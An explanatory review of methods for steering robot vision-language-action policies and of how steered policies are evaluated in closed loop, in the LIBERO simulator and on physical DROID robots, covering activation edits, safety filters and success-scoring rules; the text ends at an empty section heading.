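# Closed-loop evaluation of steered robot policies in simulation and on physical robots

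## What is a steered robot policy, and what is a closed-loop test?

A robot policy is a program that turns a robot's observations (camera images, joint positions, a written instruction) into its next movements. Many current policies learn to do this from recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. Steering means changing how a policy behaves while it runs, without retraining its own weights. For example, someone might steer a policy to keep the arm lower over the table or to hold an object differently. Testing a steered policy means checking whether its behavior changed as intended and whether the robot can still do its task.

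In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm the task of picking up a mug full of coffee. If the gripper closes on the rim, one of its fingers ends up in the coffee, so the user wants it to take the handle. It matters both whether the arm takes the handle and whether it still picks up the mug.

Completing a task is weak evidence that a robot followed the user's request about how to do it, and following the request is weak evidence that it completed the task. If the user asks an arm to lift a mug by the handle, an arm that lifts it by the rim completes the task but ignores the request, while one that grasps the handle and then drops the mug follows the request but fails the task. If the user asked only that the gripper stay below a certain height, an arm that never moved would comply. Even success on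 an instructed task may not show that the policy used the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Not in Control* that many robot datasets repeatedly pair the same scene with the same task, so a policy may produce the right movement from the image alone, whatever the instruction.

### How a policy produces actions

An action is a short list of numbers. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark described below, each action has seven numbers: three for how far the gripper should move, three for how it should turn, and one for opening or closing it. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) describes this format, in which every number is between −1 and 1.

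Most of the policies in the steering literature are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text to relate pictures to words. Its developers then train it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs actions. They start from a vision-language model because robot data is scarce. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the largest manipulation datasets of the time held between 100,000 and a million examples, far too few to teach a network from scratch to recognize the variety of objects in the world. A vision-language model can already recognize things like mugs and handles before it is trained on robot data.

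There are two common ways to get actions out of such a model. One is to treat an action as text. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, produces its actions the same way. Its developers divided the range of each of the seven numbers in an action into 256 equal bins, leaving out the most extreme one per cent of training values at either end, and assigned the bins to the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary. The model predicts seven tokens in a row, and software converts them back into a movement. If the vertical movements in the training data covered a range of 2 cm, one bin would be about 0.08 mm wide, so rounding is rarely a problem. Speed is a bigger limitation, as OpenVLA produces only about six actions a second on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

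The other design leaves images and words to the vision-language model and adds a second, smaller network, the action expert, to generate the movement. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built theirs with about 300 million parameters, next to a vision-language model of three billion. The action expert works by flow matching. It begins with random numbers arranged in the shape of an action sequence and shifts them, a little at a time, towards a sequence that suits the observation. Write A(s) for the half-finished sequence at stage s, where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), and v for the direction of change that the expert computes from A(s) and the observation o. Each update is then

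A(s + 0.1) = A(s) + 0.1 · v(A(s), o)

and ten updates complete the sequence. Because the starting noise differs from call to call, the same policy can produce different movements from the same observation. That is one reason why a single attempt proves so little. The successor model π0.5, which Buurmeijer and colleagues steered in their closed-loop tests, has the same two-part layout.

A policy's design affects where an edit to its activations, the numbers it computes internally, can change the action. In a token-based VLA, the action comes from the final layer of the language model. In the flow-matching design, as Buurmeijer and colleagues explain, the action expert can also use the intermediate layers, so a change halfway up the vision-language model can affect the action through more than one route. Some policies don't fit neatly into either family. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA,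 outputs real-valued actions directly instead of refining them from noise. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists this among the simpler options.

Many policies also predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, each time they are called. π0 predicts fifty actions at once, but Black and colleagues executed only the first 16 on arms that take 20 commands a second, and the first 25 on robots that take 50. The policy then receives a fresh observation and predicts a new chunk, which is called replanning. The policy in *MiniWAM* (2026) executes the first ten actions of a sixteen-action chunk, while the one in *FRAM* (Ito, Hiruma and colleagues, 2026) executes the whole chunk. *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?* (Li, Blank and colleagues, 2026) compares six architectures with chunk lengths from 5 to 32 steps.

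Between two calls to the network, the robot moves without using new camera images. On π0's schedule, this lasts 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, long enough for a mug to slip. Steering by editing activations is subject to the same delay, because the edit acts inside the network's computation and can't change a chunk of actions the network has already produced. An edit switched on just after a call has no effect until the next call.

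### Rollouts, features and constraints

One attempt at a task, from a starting state to success, failure or the time limit, is a rollout. In the notation of Buurmeijer and colleagues, a rollout leaves behind a trajectory

τ = (τ₀, τ₁, τ₂, …), with τₜ = (wₜ, aₜ)

where wₜ is everything the policy received at step t (images, instruction, the robot's own joint and gripper readings) and aₜ is the action that the robot then took. Trajectories differ in length, because some attempts finish sooner than others.

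A behavioural feature, written ξ(τ), is any measurable property of that record, and it assigns a value to the whole trajectory. For the mug, ξ(τ) could be 1 if the gripper took the handle and 0 if it took the rim. For a limit on height, ξ(τ) could be the greatest lift, in metres, while the arm carries the object. The value can come from a sensor or from a person who watches the video and writes down "handle".

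A constraint requires ξ(τ) to lie in a set C of acceptable values. For the mug, C contains only the number 1. In one simulated test, Buurmeijer and colleagues allowed a lift of at most 0.10 m, so C contained every value up to 0.10. In another, they required a lift of at least 0.20 m. Task success is a separate yes-or-no function of the same trajectory. A tester can therefore answer the two questions about the mug separately, then count the rollouts in which both answers are yes.

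Some features, such as the gripper's current height, have a value at every step, while others are defined only over a whole rollout. The choice of grasp falls in between, and a steering method can influence it during only part of the rollout. While the arm is still far from the mug, there may be nothing yet to distinguish a handle grasp from a rim grasp, and once the fingers have closed on the rim, no later intervention can undo that choice.

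### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to test a policy is an open-loop test, which replays a recorded demonstration. The tester feeds the policy the recorded observations one after another and compares its predicted actions with the demonstrator's. No robot carries out the predicted actions, so they don't affect the next observation. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated robot carries out the predicted actions, and the results determine what the policy observes next.

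Suppose a gripper has to travel in a straight line to the mug's handle in fifty steps, and the policy has one constant fault: every command carries the gripper 2 mm too far to the left. An open-loop test on recordings in which the gripper is always on the line will report an error of 2 mm per step. What happens on the robot depends on how the policy responds once the gripper is off the line, and the recordings contain no such moment. If e is the sideways offset and the policy removes a fraction k of it at each step, then

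eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) · eₜ + 2 mm, starting from e₀ = 0

The table follows the offset, in millimetres, for four policies that would all get the same score in the open-loop test.

| After step | No correction (k = 0) | Removes half the offset at every step (k = 0.5) | Removes half the offset, but only replans every ten steps | Drifts further when off the line (k = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
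| 10 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | 30 | 66 |
| 50 | 100 | 4 | 39 | 419 |

The first policy misses the mug by 10 cm. The second settles 4 mm off target and probably grips the mug. The third corrects as strongly as the second, but it acts on a new observation only once per ten-step chunk, and its offset levels off at 40 mm, which is most likely too large to grasp a handle. The replanning interval is therefore part of what a closed-loop test measures, and results obtained at different intervals don't quite describe the same system.

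The fourth column exaggerates a real mechanism. Demonstrators mostly keep to sensible paths, so a policy has little training data on how to act away from them and tends to make larger errors there. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), which concerns robots working alongside people, uses a simple model in which the robot errs at each step with some probability, and each error raises the probability of another by a fixed amount until the robot errs at every step. Besides the arm's position, a small error can alter later camera images, where the objects lie and how the gripper touches them, as *WorldToken* (2026) notes.

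Recordings also leave out whole kinds of failure. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) gives the example of an arm that never leaves its rest pose. Demonstrations never contain that situation because the demonstrator always moved.

The replay test has a further defect for steered policies, which are supposed to depart from what they would otherwise have done. If the demonstrator took the mug by the rim, a policy steered to reach for the handle will score badly against the recording because the steering worked. Departing can also put the robot in positions that neither the demonstrations nor the unsteered policy ever reached, while an edited network controls it. Users most need to know whether the robot can finish the task from those positions, and the only way to find out is to run the policy.

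Open-loop tests are still useful because they are quick and hold the observations fixed, so any difference between steered and unsteered outputs must come from the edit (or from sampling noise, if the tester has not fixed that too). Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran one closed-loop and one open-loop test on the same physical arm. In the closed-loop test, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket under steering meant to make it move higher or lower. The arm carried out the steered actions, and the researchers recorded how high the gripper rose. The second test shows that a test on a real robot can still be open-loop with respect to the steering. The arm placed a toy seal on a plate, and the steering was meant to change its speed. The researchers computed the actions of every steered version at each step but executed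 only those of the unsteered policy, so all versions worked from identical observations. This let them compare commanded speeds, but it did not show whether an arm moving at the steered speed would still have put the seal on the plate.

Black and colleagues write that their robots execute chunks of actions "open-loop", meaning that the policy receives no new observation until its next call. A test of such a policy is still closed-loop if the robot carries out the chunks and the policy then observes the results.

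### LIBERO and the DROID platform

LIBERO is the simulator used most often to test steered VLAs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) originally designed it to study robots that learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. They generated 130 tabletop tasks, each with a written instruction and fifty demonstrations by human operators. The simulated robot is a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the set-up Ito and colleagues describe, the policy receives images from a camera that views the scene from outside and another on the robot's wrist.

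Researchers now commonly run four suites of ten tasks:

- **LIBERO-Spatial:** every task is to put a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls, and only their position tells the right one from the wrong one.
- **LIBERO-Object:** each task is to pick up and place a different object.
- **LIBERO-Goal:** the objects and their layout stay the same, and only the goal changes.
- **LIBERO-Long** (also called LIBERO-10): tasks with several stages, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and then closing the drawer.

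The remaining ninety tasks form LIBERO-90, which some studies use as a separate, larger test. A typical full run, such as the one in *MiniWAM*, consists of fifty attempts at each of the forty tasks, or 2,000 rollouts, and each attempt starts from a saved arrangement of the objects. The simulator checks whether the robot has met the goal. For steering studies, saving the starting states makes it easy to run the steered and unsteered policies from exactly the same position.

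*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is both a dataset and the robot platform used to collect it. To gather demonstrations from many real places with matching robots, thirteen institutions built the same platform. It has a Franka Panda arm with a Robotiq gripper, two cameras on adjustable tripods and a third on the wrist, all on a height-adjustable desk with wheels. The operator guides the arm with hand-held virtual-reality controllers, and the system records actions 15 times a second. The dataset holds 76,000 successful demonstrations, about 350 hours, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings.

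For testing, the shared hardware matters at least as much as the data. Developers have released versions of π0-FAST (a token-based relative of π0) and π0.5 for this platform, so a laboratory that owns the platform can steer a policy without first training it on its own robot. Häon and colleagues had a different arm, a UR5, which the released model could not operate well enough, so they first had to train the model on 75 demonstrations of one task and 120 of the other. They deliberately varied the height and speed of those demonstrations, so the policy had already learned from examples of the behaviour that steering was later meant to elicit.

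Unlike LIBERO, the DROID platform cannot repeat a test exactly. Someone has to put the mug back by hand after every attempt, never in quite the same place, and Cowling estimates that each rollout on a real robot takes minutes of a person's attention. Hardware tests therefore tend to be small. Buurmeijer and colleagues, for example, ran fifty rollouts per method on each of their three hardware tasks.

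## How do the steering methods work?

Steering methods differ in where they act between the camera image and the robot's movement, and in what they require before use. Some need only the policy's weights, while others need labelled rollouts or separate training for each task. Most edit activations, so it helps to know a little more about how transformers work.

A transformer splits its input (image patches, words of the instruction, joint readings) into tokens and keeps a vector for each one. In the policies below, each vector has between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds an update to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Later layers compute their updates from this total, so changing it halfway through the network can alter the action the policy outputs.

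### Overwriting neurons chosen by their words

Part of each update comes from a feed-forward network, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + fₘ(x)·wₘ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, which changes with the input x, and wᵢ is the neuron's value vector, which is fixed after training. A neuron therefore always moves the residual stream along the same line, and the input determines how far.

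Häon and colleagues interpret a neuron by applying the last step of the language model to the neuron's value vector. This step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens show which words the neuron promotes. For one neuron in the fifteenth layer of π0, these include "tough", "strength" and "toughness". OpenVLA has about 350,000 such neurons, too many to read one by one, so in some simulated tests the researchers used a nearest-neighbour search to group neurons with similar words. For the physical arm, they searched each neuron's top ten tokens for a keyword such as "low" and took the six neurons with the most matches. They used two keywords, "slow" and "safe", for the "slow" group.

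The intervention replaces the activations of the chosen neurons with a constant α and leaves all others alone:

f̃ᵢ(x) = α if neuron i is in the group, and fᵢ(x) otherwise

On the arm, α was 10. Setting a chosen neuron's activation to α changes the layer's output by (α − fᵢ(x))·wᵢ, so the effect depends on fᵢ(x), the activation the neuron would otherwise have had. If that activation is 2, the edit adds 8wᵢ to the output. If it is 12, the edit subtracts 2wᵢ, which weakens a neuron it was supposed to strengthen.

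This method is attractive because it requires no labels, rollouts or training. However, the word lists are the only evidence for what a neuron does, and some of them are ambiguous. One of the six "low" neurons promotes "low" and "high" about equally, and another promotes "low", "medium" and "high". These two look more like neurons for height words in general. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron associated with "up" in one task may behave differently in another. α also has no physical unit, so a user who wants the gripper to stay below 10 cm has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

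### Reading a quantity and correcting it

The method of Buurmeijer and colleagues lets the user state the limit directly. First they average the vectors of all tokens at some layer into a single vector x. Then they fit an observer, a linear function that estimates the feature of interest from x:

ξ̂ = Wᵀx + b

Fitting W and b requires activations paired with known values of the feature. For a continuous quantity such as height, the fit minimises squared error; for a yes-or-no feature such as grasp type, it minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The robot's own sensors can supply the heights, but someone may have to label the grasps by hand. In their closed-loop tests, the researchers fitted the observers to fifty rollouts of the unsteered policy. Only seven of the policy's fifty mug rollouts ended with a grasp of the handle, so the observer had few examples of the behaviour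 the user wanted.

While the robot runs, a controller checks the reading ξ̂ at every call to the network. If the reading lies between the user's limits ξmin and ξmax, the controller does nothing. Otherwise it adds the smallest vector u that brings the reading back to the nearer limit:

u = (ξmax − ξ̂) · W / ‖W‖² if the reading is too high

u = (ξmin − ξ̂) · W / ‖W‖² if the reading is too low

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with W = (3, 4), a reading of 0.30 and an upper limit of 0.10. Then ‖W‖² = 3² + 4² = 25, and

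u = (0.10 − 0.30) · (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.024, −0.032)

Adding u changes the reading by 3 × (−0.024) + 4 × (−0.032) = −0.20, which brings it to 0.10. The length of u is 0.04. Changing only the first number would take a shift of 0.067 to have the same effect on the reading. The shortest correction is always parallel to W, because movement at right angles to W doesn't change the reading.

The controller adds the same u to every token. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that this is the smallest edit, measured over all the tokens together, that moves their average by u. If the controller instead changed only one of 100 tokens, it would have to move that token by 100·u, and the edit measured this way would be ten times as large. The calculation is so simple that it adds only about 1% to the time of each call.

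The formula guarantees only that the observer's reading will stay below 10 cm, not that the gripper will, as Buurmeijer and colleagues note. The observer is an approximation fitted to unedited activations, and it may be less accurate on edited ones. More importantly, a network can carry information in a direction that its later layers hardly use, so changing the reading may have little effect on the action. In principle, the edit could even raise the gripper. If W picks up the gripper's current height rather than where it is about to go, lowering the reading makes the activations resemble those of a low arm, and a policy might respond to a low arm by lifting it. The average over tokens doesn't fully determine the action either, and the gripper's actual height also depends on the motors, the mug and the table.

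### Adjusting the strength while the robot moves

The observer takes its measurement inside the network, whereas CTRL-STEER, the method Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) present in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measures the robot itself. CTRL-STEER still overwrites neurons, but it replaces the constant α with a value that a controller recalculates at each step. The paper calls this closed-loop steering and calls a constant α open-loop. This distinction is separate from the one between closed-loop and open-loop tests. For example, Häon and colleagues' penguin experiment was a closed-loop test of open-loop steering.

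One argument for feedback is that OpenVLA's neurons can't encode the arm's actual speed, so something outside the network has to measure it. The model computes each action from the current observation alone, and a single camera image doesn't show how fast the arm is moving.

The researchers choose ten neurons by their words, starting from "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", and discard by hand those with mixed meanings. At each step they compute the error eₜ = c* − cₜ, the gap between a target c* and the measured value cₜ. For height, the target is twice the gripper's starting height. For speed, it is 30 cm per second. A PID controller, a standard device in engineering, turns the error into a steering strength:

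αₜ = K_P · eₜ + K_I · (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_D · (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The first term responds to the present error, the second grows while an error persists, and the third responds to how quickly the error is changing. Babu and colleagues set the three gains to 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0. If the gripper stays 0.5 m below its target, αₜ is 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 on the first step, 4.5 by the tenth and 7 by the twentieth. If the gap then shrinks to 0.4 m, αₜ falls to 6.7. The researchers limit αₜ to between 0 and 20 because stronger edits had disrupted the tasks.

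The controller applies a single number to all ten neurons, but the pool they came from covers opposite directions, so it isn't obvious why a larger number should raise the arm. Also, if αₜ replaces the activation, as in the formula, then αₜ = 0 silences the neurons rather than leaving the policy unchanged.

A PID controller also has no information about whether the task is going well. Babu and colleagues therefore built a second controller, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. Its inputs are the activations of the ten neurons, their change since the last step, its own previous output and the fraction of the time limit that has passed. It outputs a separate strength for each neuron. The reward at each step is

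rₜ = r_steer(t) + λ · r_task

where r_steer is the current height or speed and r_task rewards completion of the task. The researchers tried values of λ from 100 to 1,000. Such large values make sense if success pays once, while height pays at each of up to 900 steps.

The controller starts from the PID controller's behaviour and is then trained on the task. Each new task needs a new controller. This still counts as steering because the policy's own weights never change, but it requires far more preparation than steering with a list of neurons.

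### Filtering towards past successes

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) aim to make the robot succeed more often, rather than to let a user choose how it moves. They suspect that the vision-language model usually represents the task well enough but that the action expert uses this representation poorly. They therefore edit the action expert, whereas the methods described so far edit the language model.

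COAST starts with fifteen rollouts of the task, each labelled as a success or a failure. From the activations in the successful rollouts, the researchers compute a covariance matrix R, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, and from R a matrix called a conceptor:

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The α here, called the aperture, is a setting unrelated to the α of the value vectors. A conceptor works as a soft filter. If the activations have variance λ along some direction, C multiplies their component along that direction by λ / (λ + α⁻²). With α = 1, a component with variance 9 keeps 90% of its size, one with variance 1 keeps half, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%.

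A second conceptor describes the failures. To isolate what is specific to success, Miao and colleagues combine the two with matrix versions of the logical operations NOT and AND:

NOT C = I − C

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

C_steer = C_success AND (NOT C_failure)

Applying C_steer at full strength would disturb the policy too much, so they blend it with the identity. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the proportions, and each activation h becomes

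h′ = hMᵀ, with M = (1 − β)I + βC_steer

The table shows this calculation for four directions. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that both conceptors filter along the same set of directions. The last two columns show how much of its original size each direction keeps.

| Where the activations vary | C_success | C_failure | C_steer | Kept at β = 0.1 | Kept at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
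| Mainly in successes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 98.2% | 94.5% |
| In both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 91.0% | 73.0% |
| In neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 91.0% | 73.0% |
| Mainly in failures | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 71.6% |

The gate preserves the directions specific to success and shrinks the rest, shrinking failure directions barely more than neutral ones. It never amplifies any direction. The method assumes that the directions that matter for the outcome are those in which the activations vary a lot. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since activations may also vary with the mug's position.

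The method has three versions. The global version uses the same gate at every denoising step, the steps that turn noise into an action chunk. The per-step version fits a separate gate for each of these steps. The positive-only version leaves out failed rollouts, and it is the only option when a policy succeeds in all fifteen. For every version, someone has to choose the layer, the aperture and β, usually separately for each task.

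Miao and colleagues compare COAST with a simpler and older recipe, contrastive activation addition. It takes the difference between the average activation in successes and in failures, scales it to length 1 to get a vector v, and adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αv

Adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount in one direction, whereas a conceptor can treat hundreds of directions differently. Neither formula has a term for a distance limit such as 10 cm. But the algebra doesn't require the labels to mean success and failure, so a user could in principle label rollouts "handle" and "rim" instead. Miao and colleagues warn that someone could also build the same operator to steer towards failure.

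### Editing features that a second network has found

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason why their word lists can mislead. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …, with at most k of the coefficients z different from zero

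Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the difference between a model's activations and their reconstruction, and uses no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 2,048 directions for a language-model layer of π0.5, with at most 100 active at once. People then interpret each direction, or feature, by looking at the moments in the recordings when it is most active. For instance, feature 128 is active when the gripper is above the target object, just before a grasp.

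To steer with a feature, the researchers add its direction v, which has length 1, to every token at every denoising step:

y′ = y + αv

In the closed-loop tests, steering began at the tenth time step and stayed on. Steering with feature 128 made the arm hover over the object without picking it up.

An observer looks for a direction that matches a quantity the user names, whereas a sparse autoencoder supplies a set of directions that may not include one the user wants. There may be few usable directions to choose from. Swann and colleagues sorted the features into general ones, which respond to the same event in many different scenes, and memorised ones, which are tied to particular demonstrations. In one layer of a π0.5 model trained on LIBERO, their classifier counted only 32 of 2,044 features as general, though this figure is rough because the classifier was trained on just thirty hand-labelled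 examples. They also found that many features with a clear meaning had a weak or unpredictable effect when used for steering, since a direction can track an event without helping to cause it.

A single direction is also an awkward way to represent something like the gripper's position, which has three coordinates. A sparse autoencoder tends to break such a quantity into pieces, with one feature for each region of space. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces single directions with blocks of three. The sum looks the same, but each coefficient becomes a set of three numbers and each dictionary entry a set of three directions:

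x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …, with at most k active blocks

The overall size of a block's three numbers shows how strongly the feature is present, and their proportions show which variant it is. The version used for steering has 21 active blocks, or 63 numbers, and the sparse autoencoder in the comparison has 63 active features. The researchers trained both on about 50 million activations, collected by running recorded DROID demonstrations through the policy, here a VLA called MolmoAct2.

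Their edits redirect the robot from one object to another. Suppose the instruction names a banana and the edit should send the arm to an apple. The researchers run the policy with each of the two words and rank the features by how much they differ. They add features to the edit one by one until it has at least 75% of the effect of swapping the whole activation, then remove any that turn out to be unnecessary. There are three places to apply such an edit:

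- **At the word for the object, in layer 3:** the selected features take the values they would have had if the instruction had said "apple".
- **At 63 image tokens that cover the table, in layer 7:** the features take their values from a mirrored scene in which the two objects have changed places.
- **At the token from which the model produces its action, in layer 23:** the edit adds a fixed vector that shifts the represented target position.

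Only the first of these was tested in closed loop. The other two depend on where things are in the image or in space, so a fixed edit becomes outdated as soon as the arm moves something. An ordinary user would find it easier to type "apple" than to use any of these edits. The edit is mainly useful as evidence about which activations determine the choice of object.

### Interventions outside the network

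A user can often pursue the same goal without changing the activations, and a steering method is hard to justify if it does no better than these alternatives. The easiest alternative is **prompting**, or changing the instruction. Häon and colleagues put the desired quality in front of the usual command, as in "low place penguin in basket". Buurmeijer and colleagues tried two prompts for a wine bottle in LIBERO, one about where to grasp the bottle and one about the direction of approach. Prompting needs no preparation, but it can only work if the policy has learned to connect such words with ways of moving. A policy has had little opportunity to learn this if its training instructions name only objects and destinations.

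**Rejection sampling** exploits the random noise in policies such as π0.5. The policy generates up to K action chunks from the same observation, and a program executes one that respects the limit. If none does, it executes the one that violates the limit least. If each chunk has a probability p of being acceptable, and the draws are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^K

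If each sample has a probability of p = 0.01 of moving in the desired way, the chance that at least one of K samples does so is about 5% with K = 5 and 63% with K = 100. If the policy never moves in the desired way, taking more samples will not help. Buurmeijer and colleagues also measured computing time. Each call took 16% longer than normal with K = 5 and almost seven times as long as normal with K = 100.

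**Action clipping** changes the policy's command. If the gripper has been lifted 9 cm, the limit is 10 cm and the policy commands another 3 cm upwards, the program cuts the command to 1 cm. Clipping usually includes a safety margin because the arm doesn't follow commands perfectly. A minimum height is harder to enforce, because the program has to add upward movement and the arm can rise only a little in a single step. Buurmeijer and colleagues needed a margin of 4 cm to start the correction early enough. Both clipping and rejection sampling need a rule for predicting from the command whether the movement will respect the limit. For height, simple arithmetic is enough. There is no equally simple rule for predicting whether a movement will end with the fingers around a mug's handle, and Buurmeijer and colleagues used these two comparison methods only for limits on height.

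**Safety filters** are a more careful form of clipping. *FAITH* (2026) describes the general method, in which the filter selects the action closest to the one the policy proposed from all the actions that satisfy a safety condition. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller also makes the smallest change that satisfies a constraint, but to an activation instead of the movement.

In many filters the condition comes from a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive or zero exactly when the state is safe. The filter then solves

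minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

where u is the action and γ a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions in place of γh.) The condition says that the safety margin h may shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets. For a height limit of 10 cm, h is 0.10 − z, where z is the current height in metres, and the condition becomes

upward speed ≤ γ · (0.10 − z)

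With γ = 2 per second, the arm may rise at up to 10 cm per second at a height of 5 cm and up to 2 cm per second at 9 cm, and it may not rise any further at the limit. The arm therefore slows as it approaches the limit, whereas simple clipping would stop it abruptly.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put such a filter behind π0.5 to prevent collisions. A vision-language model names the most critical obstacle in the scene, for example a red milk carton. An object detector finds it in the image, depth cameras supply its position, and a program fits an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h measures the distance between the two. The researchers prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. These are strong conditions. For example, the program discards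 the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre to remove stray measurements, but some of those points could belong to the obstacle. The proof also doesn't cover the robot's elbow or a second obstacle. Still, it gives a guarantee about physical movement, which no activation edit can offer, and Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that their method and such filters could complement each other.

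*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these filters as fast and minimally invasive, which is true of each action, but many small corrections can add up to a large change over a rollout. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that a filter may correct the policy repeatedly and hold the arm at an obstacle's edge with no way around it. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in control theory terms in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. A filter can give a well-behaved controller new resting points where it gets stuck, or make it loop endlessly. *FAITH* notes that if no available action satisfies the condition, the recipe doesn't define which action would do the least harm.

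Writing down h is easy for a height limit but hard for something like "don't spill". *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes attempts to learn the safety condition from data. If the training data are labeled only "safe" or "unsafe", the learned function may not indicate danger until the last moment. Some of these learned filters also switch to a separate safety policy when danger is near, rather than looking for the closest safe action. One such filter kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag, but also from lifting the bag.

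## How are task success and constraint satisfaction scored?

A test of a steered policy needs one rule for deciding whether the robot completed the task and another for deciding whether it satisfied the constraint. Small differences in these rules can change what a result means.

### Success in LIBERO

Each task in LIBERO (Liu et al.) has a goal made up of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the scene. Some describe a single object, such as Open(X), and others relate two objects, such as On(A, B) or In(A, B). If the robot has to put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer, the goal is that the bowl is in the drawer and the drawer is closed. The rollout ends as a success the first time all the predicates are true at once.

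The check covers only the state of the scene at that moment, not how hard the arm pressed or what it knocked over on the way. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the success conditions for all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and for twenty tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to pass a block from one arm to the other and put it down at a target. The program checks the block's final position and whether the right gripper is open, but not whether the arms exchanged the block.

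A rollout that runs out of steps counts as a failure. *RoboThink* (2026) lists the first three step limits in the table as LIBERO's standard limits, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues use the fourth. The last column assumes the simulator's default rate of 20 steps per second.

| Suite | Step limit | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 220 | 11 s |
| LIBERO-Object | 280 | 14 s |
| LIBERO-Goal | 300 | 15 s |
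| LIBERO-Long | 520 | 26 s |

These limits usually exclude about ten steps at the start, while the arm waits for the objects to settle. Some papers use different limits. *ELMO* (2026) allows 280 steps on LIBERO-Spatial, and *MiniWAM* allows 700 on LIBERO-Long and 400 on the other suites.

The step limit matters because a steered arm may take a longer path or move more slowly. Suppose steering makes every LIBERO-Spatial rollout 40% longer. A rollout that took 150 steps now takes 210 and still succeeds, but one that took 160 now needs 224 and fails, a fifth of a second before the bowl would have reached the plate. A fall in the success rate can therefore mean that the robot has become slower rather than unable to do the task.

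Some researchers also give credit for unfinished tasks. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026) scores each LIBERO-Long rollout by the largest share of its predicates that were true at the same time:

partial success = maximum over t of (predicates true at step t) / (all predicates)

If the robot has to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket and puts in only the soup, it scores 0.5. It keeps that score even if it later knocks the soup out. A robot that lifts the soup but drops it beside the basket scores 0. Some predicates may be true from the start. In one LIBERO-Long task, the robot has to put two moka pots on a stove that is already on and must stay on. If the stove counts as one of three predicates, a robot that never moves scores 1/3.

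### Success on a physical robot

On physical robots, a person usually decides whether a rollout succeeded, and needs a written rule for borderline cases. Zhang, Tang and colleagues give rules for two tasks on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. When the robot puts clothes in a basket, a garment may hang over the rim as long as the basket supports it and the hand has let go. When it sweeps up rubbish, tiny fragments may stay outside the dustpan, but clearly visible larger pieces may not.

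A rubric can also award points for progress. The same researchers divide each task into stages, such as grasping, moving and releasing an object, and record the stage at which a rollout decisively failed. If a steering edit is meant to change the grasp and the extra failures all occur during the grasp, the edit is a likely cause.

Average progress can't replace the success rate, because policies with the same average progress can have different success rates. If a rubric gives a quarter of the points each for reaching a mug, grasping it, lifting it and setting it down, a policy that finishes half its rollouts and never reaches the mug in the others averages 50%. A policy that grasps the mug every time but never lifts it also averages 50%, with a success rate of zero.

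### Success at what?

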